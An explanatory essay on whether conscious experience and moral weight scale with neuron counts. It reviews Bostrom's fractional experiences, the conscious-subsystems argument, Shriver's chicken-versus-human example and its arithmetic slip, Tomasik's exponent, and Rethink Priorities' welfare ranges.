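Bostrom also considers insulation that leaks. At every junction and every moment, a signal can cross between the halves with some probability *P*. If *P* is 1, there is one computer, and if *P* is 0, there are two. For values in between, the halves might by chance never interfere during a run. The same is then true of every part of the experience, so we can't say that some parts exist twice and others once. It would also be odd if a tiny change in *P* produced another experience. Bostrom concludes that the number of experiences may lie between one and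 two, for example 1.78.

The same can happen with a single computer whose parts are unreliable. If each gate gives the right output 99% of the time, a run of 1,000 operations will be free of errors about once in 23,000 tries. Bostrom asks whether a conscious program has run when such a machine completes it correctly by luck. With perfect gates it has, and with gates that give random outputs it hasn't, so he suggests that a lucky run with moderately reliable gates might produce, say, 0.85 of an experience. That experience would feel exactly like a whole one. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

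This weakens Chalmers's argument about replacing a person's neurons with chips. If the amount of her experience fell while its quality stayed the same, she would be right to say that everything looked as vivid as before.

An obvious objection to fractional numbers of experiences is that an experience either happens or doesn't. Bostrom accepts that someone could call the number indeterminate instead, though he thinks fractions would describe the same facts more precisely. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, also argue that subjects needn't come in whole numbers. They imagine a global workspace whose receiving processes form two clusters, with some information reaching both, some reaching only one, and some reaching a few processes in each. They see no reason why such a system must always have a definite number of subjects. They also mention the Hogan twins,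 whose brains overlap and who can report each other's sensations.

Many people can't imagine being 7/8 of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that it is unfair to ask them to, because there may be no one definite thing it is like to be 7/8 of a subject. They note that integrated information theory is an exception to their view, since its calculation always gives a whole number of conscious systems.

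A more practical problem is that nobody could measure Bostrom's quantity, because changing it alone wouldn't affect what anyone felt or reported. The quantity also gives little support to the claim that bigger brains have more experience, because it depends on how reliable and how separate the processes are, and a large brain isn't two copies of a small one. Bostrom notes that infants, animals and adults clearly differ in what their experience is like, but that it isn't obvious whether they also differ in its quantity.

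### The large network argument

A brain might also contain many subjects that aren't copies of each other. Doerig and colleagues point out that this is a problem for anyone who accepts that networks of fewer than ten neurons can be conscious. The human brain has enough neurons for 8.6 billion separate groups of ten. If the groups can overlap, there are about 6 × 10<sup>102</sup> of them. Most of these groups aren't connected, but even a tiny fraction of them would be an enormous number.

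A person seems to have only one stream of experience. So a defender of the theory needs a non-arbitrary rule for which groups are conscious, or must accept that the brain contains many other subjects whose experiences are never reported. Integrated information theory has such a rule, which excludes any group that overlaps with another group of higher φ. Some researchers add a similar rule to other theories, under which no conscious system can be part of a larger conscious system.

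In his best-known example, from 1978, the philosopher Ned Block imagined giving a billion people in China radios and instructions, so that for an hour they controlled an artificial body exactly as a brain would. He thought it was absurd to call the whole system conscious, and concluded that functionalism was wrong. A functionalist who accepts that the system is conscious has to allow conscious systems to contain others, since the billion people would hardly stop having experiences for the hour. Adopting the added rule avoids this, but the functionalist then has to say that the system isn't conscious, even though it does everything a brain does, merely because of what its parts are.

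### Dividing a brain into groups of a million

A conscious subsystem is a part of a brain with experiences of its own, which the whole person can't report. Three researchers associated with Rethink Priorities examine the case for such subsystems. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, give the argument two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
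2. Anything that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious when it is part of a larger conscious system.

It follows that some parts of a brain are conscious.

The argument says nothing about how many parts there are, so people add some arithmetic. If a million neurons are enough for consciousness, roughly as many as a honeybee has, a human brain has enough for

86,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 86,000 groups

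A million neurons are enough for a bee only because of how they connect. A chip with five million NAND gates has enough parts for a million adding circuits but could contain none. If a human brain were divided into 86,000 groups of a million neurons, about 69,000 would be in the cerebellum and consist almost entirely of granule cells, which don't excite each other. Another 16,000 would be in the cortex, where one group might process the edges of objects in part of the visual field but wouldn't regulate a body or select actions. Fewer than 1,000 would be in the rest of the brain.

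Fischer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect to find bee-like or fly-like brains inside ours. A fruit fly's neurons evolved to keep a fly alive, while each part of a human brain evolved to contribute to the behaviour of a whole person. They think it almost certain that no fly-sized part of a human brain does everything a fly's brain does. Also, some functions that may matter for consciousness, such as selecting what to attend to, work by combining a lot of information, so a brain is unlikely to perform them thousands of times at once. Extra neurons are more likely to make such a function precise than to duplicate it.

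Brain surgery gives another reason to doubt the first premise for small groups of neurons. If the surgically disconnected hemispheres that Colombo, Massimini and colleagues studied probably aren't conscious, a piece of cortex with only a million neurons is unlikely to be conscious either.

The first premise is much more plausible for half a brain that keeps its connections to the structures below it, because people who lose either hemisphere stay conscious. By the second premise, an ordinary person would then contain at least three subjects, one for each half and one for the whole. Few people would accept even three, though that is far fewer than 86,000.

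### Small probabilities and large numbers

Someone could concede all this and still think the possibility matters, because a small chance of a huge number of subjects is a large number on average. Fischer and colleagues work through some examples. In the first, a human brain has room for around 400 subjects the size of a chicken's brain, and each premise has a 20% chance of being true. If either premise is false, there is just one subject. The expected number is

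0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

The other examples assume subjects the size of the smallest insect brains, with a third probability for whether so few neurons are enough.

| Neurons per subject | Probability of each assumption | Expected subjects in a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.2 (two assumptions) | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 (three assumptions) | 1,076 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 (three assumptions) | 68,801 |

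The result depends mostly on how small the supposed subjects are. With ten neurons each, even a one-in-a-million chance would give an expected 8,600 subjects. So the less evidence we have about a type of subject, the more it can dominate the total, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

Fischer and colleagues recommend against acting on the hypothesis, although Michael St Jules, one of the three, had earlier argued that several leading theories support it. On global workspace theory, for example, a part of the brain could broadcast information to its own smaller parts, and it is hard to say why a broadcast must reach the whole brain to count. Fischer and colleagues reply that most evidence for these theories concerns which brain activity goes with people's reports. The theories imply conscious subsystems only if we read them as complete accounts of what consciousness is, which is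 much more controversial.

Even if a brain contains conscious subsystems, they might not feel good or bad, or their feelings might not match the person's. For example, part of a person's visual cortex might not suffer when the person does. Theories that allow consciousness in tiny groups of neurons also allow it in tiny animals, so someone who takes conscious subsystems seriously should probably take the possibility of conscious mites seriously too. An average human body carries about two million mites, which together have about 1% as many neurons as the person's brain.

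### Whether experience grows faster than the number of neurons

Adding up subsystems makes experience proportional to the number of neurons. Some people think experience grows much faster than that. They find it absurd that ten animals with 100-gram brains could together have as much experience as one animal with a one-kilogram brain, because they think consciousness comes from organising matter into a larger and more complex structure.

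One way to support this is to count possible connections between neurons, though real brains use very few of them. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons has about a hundred times as many possible pairs. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fruit fly's brain in the FlyWire connectome. If synapses grew with the square, the human brain would have nearly 400 billion times as many as the fly's. But the usual estimate of 100 trillion human synapses is only about two million times the fly's 50 million. The human figure is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of almost 200,000 for synapses to grow with the square.

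Another reply is that a large brain is a specialised whole, not a collection of small brains. This counts against treating a human brain as 86,000 bee brains, though the whole could still have more experience than its parts would have separately. Specialisation also makes any simple formula unreliable, because the result depends on which neurons we count. If experience grows with the square of the number of neurons, an elephant has about nine times as much experience as a person when we count the whole brain, but about an eighth as much when we count only the cortex. If experience grows in direct proportion to the number of neurons, the two answers are closer, at about three times as much and about a third as much.

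Integrated information theory doesn't support a general rule either, because the wiring determines whether Φ grows faster or slower than the number of neurons.

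## Should moral weight follow the number of neurons?

We can't measure how much experience a brain has, but charities and governments have to decide how much to spend on hens, fish and people. One proposal is to multiply any change in an animal's welfare by its number of neurons divided by a human's. A chicken has about 1/390 as many neurons as a person, so the same improvement would count 1/390 as much.

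### Who has proposed it

Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, compare this with the way economists use consumption to estimate how well off people are. Consumption isn't the same as well-being, but economists can measure it, and it is close enough for many purposes. For animals and humans together, they propose

total welfare = sum over all individuals of (*n*<sup>ψ</sup> × *f* × *d*)

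where *n* is a measurable stand-in for an individual's capacity for welfare, *f* is how well it is doing relative to what its species is capable of, and *d* is how long it lives. The exponent ψ (psi) sets how steeply capacity rises with *n*.

They call using the number of neurons for *n* an "overly simplistic illustration", though they think it may be good enough for global studies that lump animals into groups such as mammals and insects. A year of human life counts as much as about 344 years of mammal life if ψ is 1, and almost 120,000 years if ψ is 2. They regard both values as reasonable and suggest checking whether a policy is still best under each.

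The philosopher William MacAskill used neuron counts in his book *What We Owe the Future*. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022), he calculated that humans outweigh all farmed animals by 30 to 1, but wild fish outweigh humans by 17 to 1. In a draft that Shriver quotes, he calls using neuron counts "a very rough heuristic" and says it isn't clear whether the method gives humans too much weight or too little.

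The blogger Scott Alexander counted only neurons in the cortex, or in the equivalent part of a bird's brain. In *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), he calculated that 320 chickens would equal one human in moral value, and thought such figures fitted people's intuitions. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident in the post. After Rethink Priorities studied the question in more depth, he concluded that the match was good only after averaging out many answers that didn't fit, and that its significance was unclear.

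Even a perfect match between neuron counts and our intuitions about moral weight would be weak evidence that neuron counts measure moral weight. Shriver points out that people probably find chimpanzees cuter than pigs, pigs cuter than chickens and chickens cuter than shrimp, but nobody thinks this makes cuteness a measure of moral weight.

### Ten humans or 5,000 chickens

Shriver illustrates the method with a choice between helping ten humans and helping 5,000 chickens. Each individual helped gains two units of welfare on a ten-point scale. Humans have 86 billion neurons and chickens have 220 million, a ratio of about 390, so one unit of chicken welfare counts as 0.002564 units of human welfare.

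Humans: 10 × 2 = 20

Chickens: 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 ≈ 25.6

The method therefore favours the chickens. But in his report, Shriver gives their total as 12.82 and concludes that we should help the humans. Since 5,000 × 0.002564 is 12.82, he seems to have left out the two units that each chicken gains. A copy of the report from October 2025 still contains the mistake. The published summary, *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, keeps the ratio of 390 but drops the example without correcting the figure.

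The mistake doesn't weaken Shriver's main argument that we shouldn't rely on neuron counts alone. The bigger problem is how much the answer depends on the exponent.

| Weight grows with | Weight of one chicken (human = 1) | Chickens' total gain (humans' = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| the square of the number of neurons | 0.0000065 | 0.07 |
| the number of neurons | 0.0026 | 25.6 |
| the square root of the number of neurons | 0.051 | 506 |
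| the number of neurons to the power 2/5 | 0.092 | 919 |
| nothing (all individuals count equally) | 1 | 10,000 |

The two options are equally good when the exponent is about 1.04. Nobody has an argument precise enough to show that the right exponent is 1 rather than 1.1, so we can't use neuron counts to choose between them.

Neuron counts are more useful when the exponent hardly matters, as in Alexander's comparison of beef with chicken, which Shriver also discusses. A cow provides about 405,000 calories and a chicken about 3,000, so replacing the meat from one cow takes 135 chickens. By Alexander's rough estimate, a cow has only six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken, so one cow would outweigh 135 chickens only if the exponent were above 2.7. If the animals' welfare were all that mattered and their lives were equally bad, beef would be the better choice on almost any version of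 the method, although cattle do more damage to the climate.

Weighting animals by neuron count can also be better than giving them no weight, as most economic analyses do. According to Dusel (2025), a small but growing literature tries to include animals in cost-benefit analysis. If a pig has any welfare, zero is the wrong weight, and Shriver thinks any overestimate from neuron counts is unlikely to be larger than the underestimate from using zero. But almost any other positive weight could have the same advantage, so we still need a reason to think neurons in particular are a good guide.

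### Intelligence

One argument for giving more moral weight to animals with more neurons rests on two doubtful claims, that these animals tend to be more intelligent and that more intelligent animals matter more. Shriver says that researchers who compare general intelligence across species don't agree that it follows the number of neurons, and bees can do many things that people once thought required a large brain.

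It is also unclear why intelligence should affect how much a pain matters. A child would score lower than an adult on an intelligence test, but we don't think the child's broken arm matters less. Intelligence can make pain easier to bear, as when someone in a dentist's chair tells herself it will soon be over, but it can also make suffering worse, as when she dreads the appointment for weeks. A clever animal may therefore have more ways to suffer and to cope without feeling a given injury more strongly.

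### More or stronger feeling

A more direct argument is that extra neurons add feeling because each one contributes a little suffering or enjoyment of its own. Shriver objects that the same neuron, receiving and sending the same signals, could belong to a circuit for pain, for pleasure or for something neutral. Nothing about the neuron by itself makes it a unit of suffering, so adding one gives us no reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment.

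Perhaps neurons instead increase the total capacity of a system that has good or bad experiences as a whole. To test this, Shriver imagines replacing one connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input exactly as before, so it seems implausible that it has 62.5% more moral weight. A defender can reply, correctly, that evolution and development tend to remove neurons this useless, so the extra neurons in a real brain usually do something. But they may be identifying faces or moving a trunk rather than making pain worse.

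If extra neurons let an animal distinguish more levels of pain, the new levels might fall between the mildest and worst pain it could already feel, or some might be worse than any pain it could feel before. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls the first possibility compression and the second expansion. Only expansion would increase how much the animal can suffer, and Shriver sees no particular reason to think it more likely than compression.

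Human studies give some support to a link between pain and brain size. In 2012, Nathalie Erpelding and colleagues found that people with a thicker primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, were more sensitive to painful heat and cold. In 2008, another group gave healthy volunteers 20 minutes of painful stimulation a day for eight days and found that grey matter had increased in volume in several areas.

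But the most common finding in people with chronic pain is that areas associated with pain have shrunk. For example, Karen Davis and colleagues found a thinner cortex in people with irritable bowel syndrome. None of these studies counted neurons, and thickness is a poor measure of how many there are. Adults grow few if any new neurons in the cortex, so eight days of pain probably changed other tissue there.

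The amount of brain activity isn't a reliable guide either. When a person's pain gets worse, activity usually rises in several known areas, but two people who both rate their pain eight out of ten can have very different brain scans. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to use brain scans to recognise pain caused by heat, with over 90% accuracy. The program relied on a pattern of increases and decreases in activity across different areas, rather than on total activity.

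Shriver thinks this is what we should expect from evolution. An animal needs to pull its foot out of a fire faster than it moves away from a draught. A signal from ten neurons or ten million can produce this difference, because its effect depends on how strongly the neurons connect to whatever controls the foot. This is a good reason to doubt that a larger pain system produces stronger pain. It isn't proof, because we can compare reports of pain only between humans, whose brains differ far less in size than a human's and a hen's.

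### Enough neurons for the job

The number of neurons clearly matters in one respect, because an animal with too few couldn't be in pain at all. Pain seems to require at least some representation of the body, some way to register how bad the damage is, and some connection to behaviour, and each of these takes neurons.

This argument supports a threshold number of neurons for feeling pain. It gives no reason to think that, above the threshold, twice as many neurons would make the pain matter twice as much. If we can test directly whether an animal can do the relevant things, we don't need a neuron count to find out. For a species that nobody has tested, a count is still some evidence.

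### A brain cut in half

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues both sides and says he is undecided. He imagines a scientist who removes half of your brain, puts it in the body of someone who has died, and rewires both halves so that two people can live normal lives. If the operation adds no moral value, each of them must count half as much as you did, so weight follows brain size. But both would have a vote, and Tomasik suspects that most of us would care more about the two than about the original person, though perhaps not twice as much. That suggests we count individuals as well as brain tissue.

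He also discusses an argument from Robert Wiblin, who compares a mouse with a "Mouse+" that has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and more, so perhaps the extra machinery should add some moral weight. This is plausible if the machinery adds pleasures or pains. But if it only helps Mouse+ recognise more smells, it is hard to see why a painful shock to Mouse+ should matter more than one to the mouse.

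Tomasik's main example on the other side compares a human with a snail. Harry is exercising to music when his knee starts to hurt. At first 500 neurons signal pain, while his brain produces 500 signals of enjoyment. When only 50 neurons still signal pain, he hardly notices his knee and keeps exercising. Sam the Snail is moving towards a possible mate, with five signals of enjoyment, when an electric shock sets off 50 pain signals and Sam recoils at once. Fifty pain signals barely matter to Harry but overwhelm everything else for Sam.

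If what matters is how bad an experience is from the animal's own point of view, Sam's shock seems much worse than Harry's knee. Carl Shulman replies that if all of Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he would mostly make the same choices, but he could remember his earlier feelings and report that they had been stronger. This suggests that intensity is more than a ranking of an animal's options. Tomasik answers that Sam's reports would change in the same way if his feelings became weaker, so the comparison works only within one animal.

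A signal's share of a system's activity can't be all that matters either, because taking the animal's point of view to an extreme leads to absurd results. Computer chips contain a simple circuit called a branch predictor, which guesses what the program will do next. We could describe a wrong guess as the worst thing that can happen to the circuit, but nobody thinks it is as bad as a zebra being eaten alive.

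The philosopher Tatjana Višak gives a more careful argument for equal weight. Feelings may represent how good or bad an animal's situation is for its survival and reproduction, compared with its other options. A beetle has a worst possible situation just as a person does, so its worst feeling might be as bad as ours. This assumes that the worst feelings of beetles and people are equally intense, but a beetle could rank its options correctly even if all its feelings were faint.

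Tomasik ends up between the two sides. He thinks that small brains deserve more weight per neuron, partly because natural selection has made them efficient and a larger share of their neurons may be involved in pain. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that a human matters at most 100 times as much. If weight grows with the number of neurons raised to a power α, then

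100,000<sup>α</sup> = 100, so α = 2/5

This is where the 2/5 in the table comes from. The exponent is his intuition about cockroaches expressed as a number, so it gives that intuition no independent support. In *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*, Browning similarly complains that the numbers used across the field to quantify suffering usually come from unreliable and subjective processes.

Tomasik adds that the right exponent may depend on whether we are weighing a single injury or the total suffering in an animal's life. He expects the importance of a single injury to grow more slowly with brain size, because a punch in the face doesn't make every part of a large brain suffer. Many parts carry on with their usual work.

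### Scoring abilities instead

Hitting a raccoon might matter less than hitting a person for two reasons. The raccoon might feel less pain, or its pain might count for less even if it is equally intense. The philosopher David DeGrazia calls these unequal interests and unequal consideration. Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project allows only for unequal interests. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, the project counts equally intense pains the same no matter who feels them, so the question is how intense an animal's experiences can be.

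The project estimates each species' welfare range, the distance between the best and worst experiences its members can have. The researchers looked for evidence of more than 90 traits in farmed species, including signs of emotion and types of learning. They used several models to turn the traits into a range, with the human range set at 1. Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* that a single figure, such as 0.45 for pigs, hides how uncertain the estimate is. The team therefore ran many simulations for eighteen kinds of organism and included the chance that each has no experiences.

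The central estimate for chickens was about 0.33. At that value, the 5,000 chickens in Shriver's example would gain the equivalent of about 3,300 human units, compared with 20 for the humans. But most of the simulated values fell between 0.002 and 0.87, and the lower end of that range is close to the value based on neuron counts.

The project's leader later edited a book about it, *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024), which presents the project as the work of a team from several disciplines. The book's web page describes the results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". A comment on *Longtermism and animals* points out that the book's welfare ranges are close to the number of neurons raised to the power 0.188. By that formula, a chicken would again get about 0.33, and the 25 billion chickens that MacAskill says are alive at any one time would together count about as much as the world's eight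 billion people. The fit doesn't show that neurons determine welfare, since animals with more neurons may have more of the traits on the list.

Scoring traits is better than counting neurons because it measures what a brain does, but it leaves the same problem of how to turn a number into a weight. Suppose a person has all 90 traits and some animal has 45. If every trait adds the same amount, the animal's range is half of ours. If traits strengthen each other, so that the range grows with the cube of the score, it is an eighth. We can't tell from a list of traits which is right.

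The choice of model can change the result more than tenfold. Rethink Priorities' central estimate for shrimp is about 0.03, but one of the models gives 0.43, according to a comment on *Yes shrimp matter*. That figure is a 42.6% chance that shrimp are sentient multiplied by a welfare range of 1.01, so on this model a sentient shrimp can feel slightly more than a person.

Many of the traits are also forms of intelligence, and it is unclear why they should widen an animal's range of feeling if intelligence doesn't make pain more intense. Evidence about feelings is harder to find, especially in invertebrates. Researchers also rarely show that an animal lacks a trait, so a low score may only mean that nobody has looked for the traits. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt to compare welfare across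 species, but thinks many people have too much confidence in its numbers.

Shriver recommends combining neuron counts with evidence about abilities, and giving some weight to the possibility that all animals count equally. This is sensible given how little we know. But when the possible weights for a chicken run from 0.0026, the figure from neuron counts, to 1, the average depends mostly on how much probability we give to the highest ones. A 10% chance that chickens count equally puts the average above 0.1, about forty times the figure from neuron counts.

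### What this means for moral status

Weighting beings by their number of neurons gives some moral weight to anything with a neuron, so it can't be used to determine which beings have moral status. Positions on whether consciousness depends on the kind of computation or the amount of processing differ on this, and most don't specify how much moral weight each being has.

If running the right algorithm is enough for consciousness in a system of any size, a tiny network could have moral status, provided its experiences felt good or bad. Its moral weight would depend on how good or bad they felt. Giving the network a low weight isn't enough to avoid this problem, because a computer could run billions of copies, and their combined weight could still be large.

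If consciousness depends on an algorithm that needs a minimum number of neurons, a brain with fewer can't be conscious, and neurons beyond the minimum needn't add any moral weight. Shriver's 5,000 chickens might then count for nothing or for as much as 5,000 people, and the ratio of 390 wouldn't matter in either case.

The plain amount view fits neuron weighting best, but it would make an elephant count about as much as three people, mainly because its cerebellum has so many neurons. Integrated information theory would use Φ instead of the number of neurons, but a huge grid of logic gates could have a very high Φ without anything feeling good or bad to it.

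All of this assumes that moral status depends on consciousness. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) calls such views sentientist and contrasts them with several others. On a biocentric view, being alive is enough, so an oak tree has moral status even though it has no neurons. On a relational view, some of our duties come from our ties to others, so a woman may owe her own dog care that she doesn't owe a wolf with a very similar brain. Pluralists, who accept more than one of these grounds, could use neuron counts at most to estimate the part of a being's moral claim that comes from its experiences. A family's duties to a relative who will never regain consciousness, for example, would not depend on how many of her neurons were still alive.
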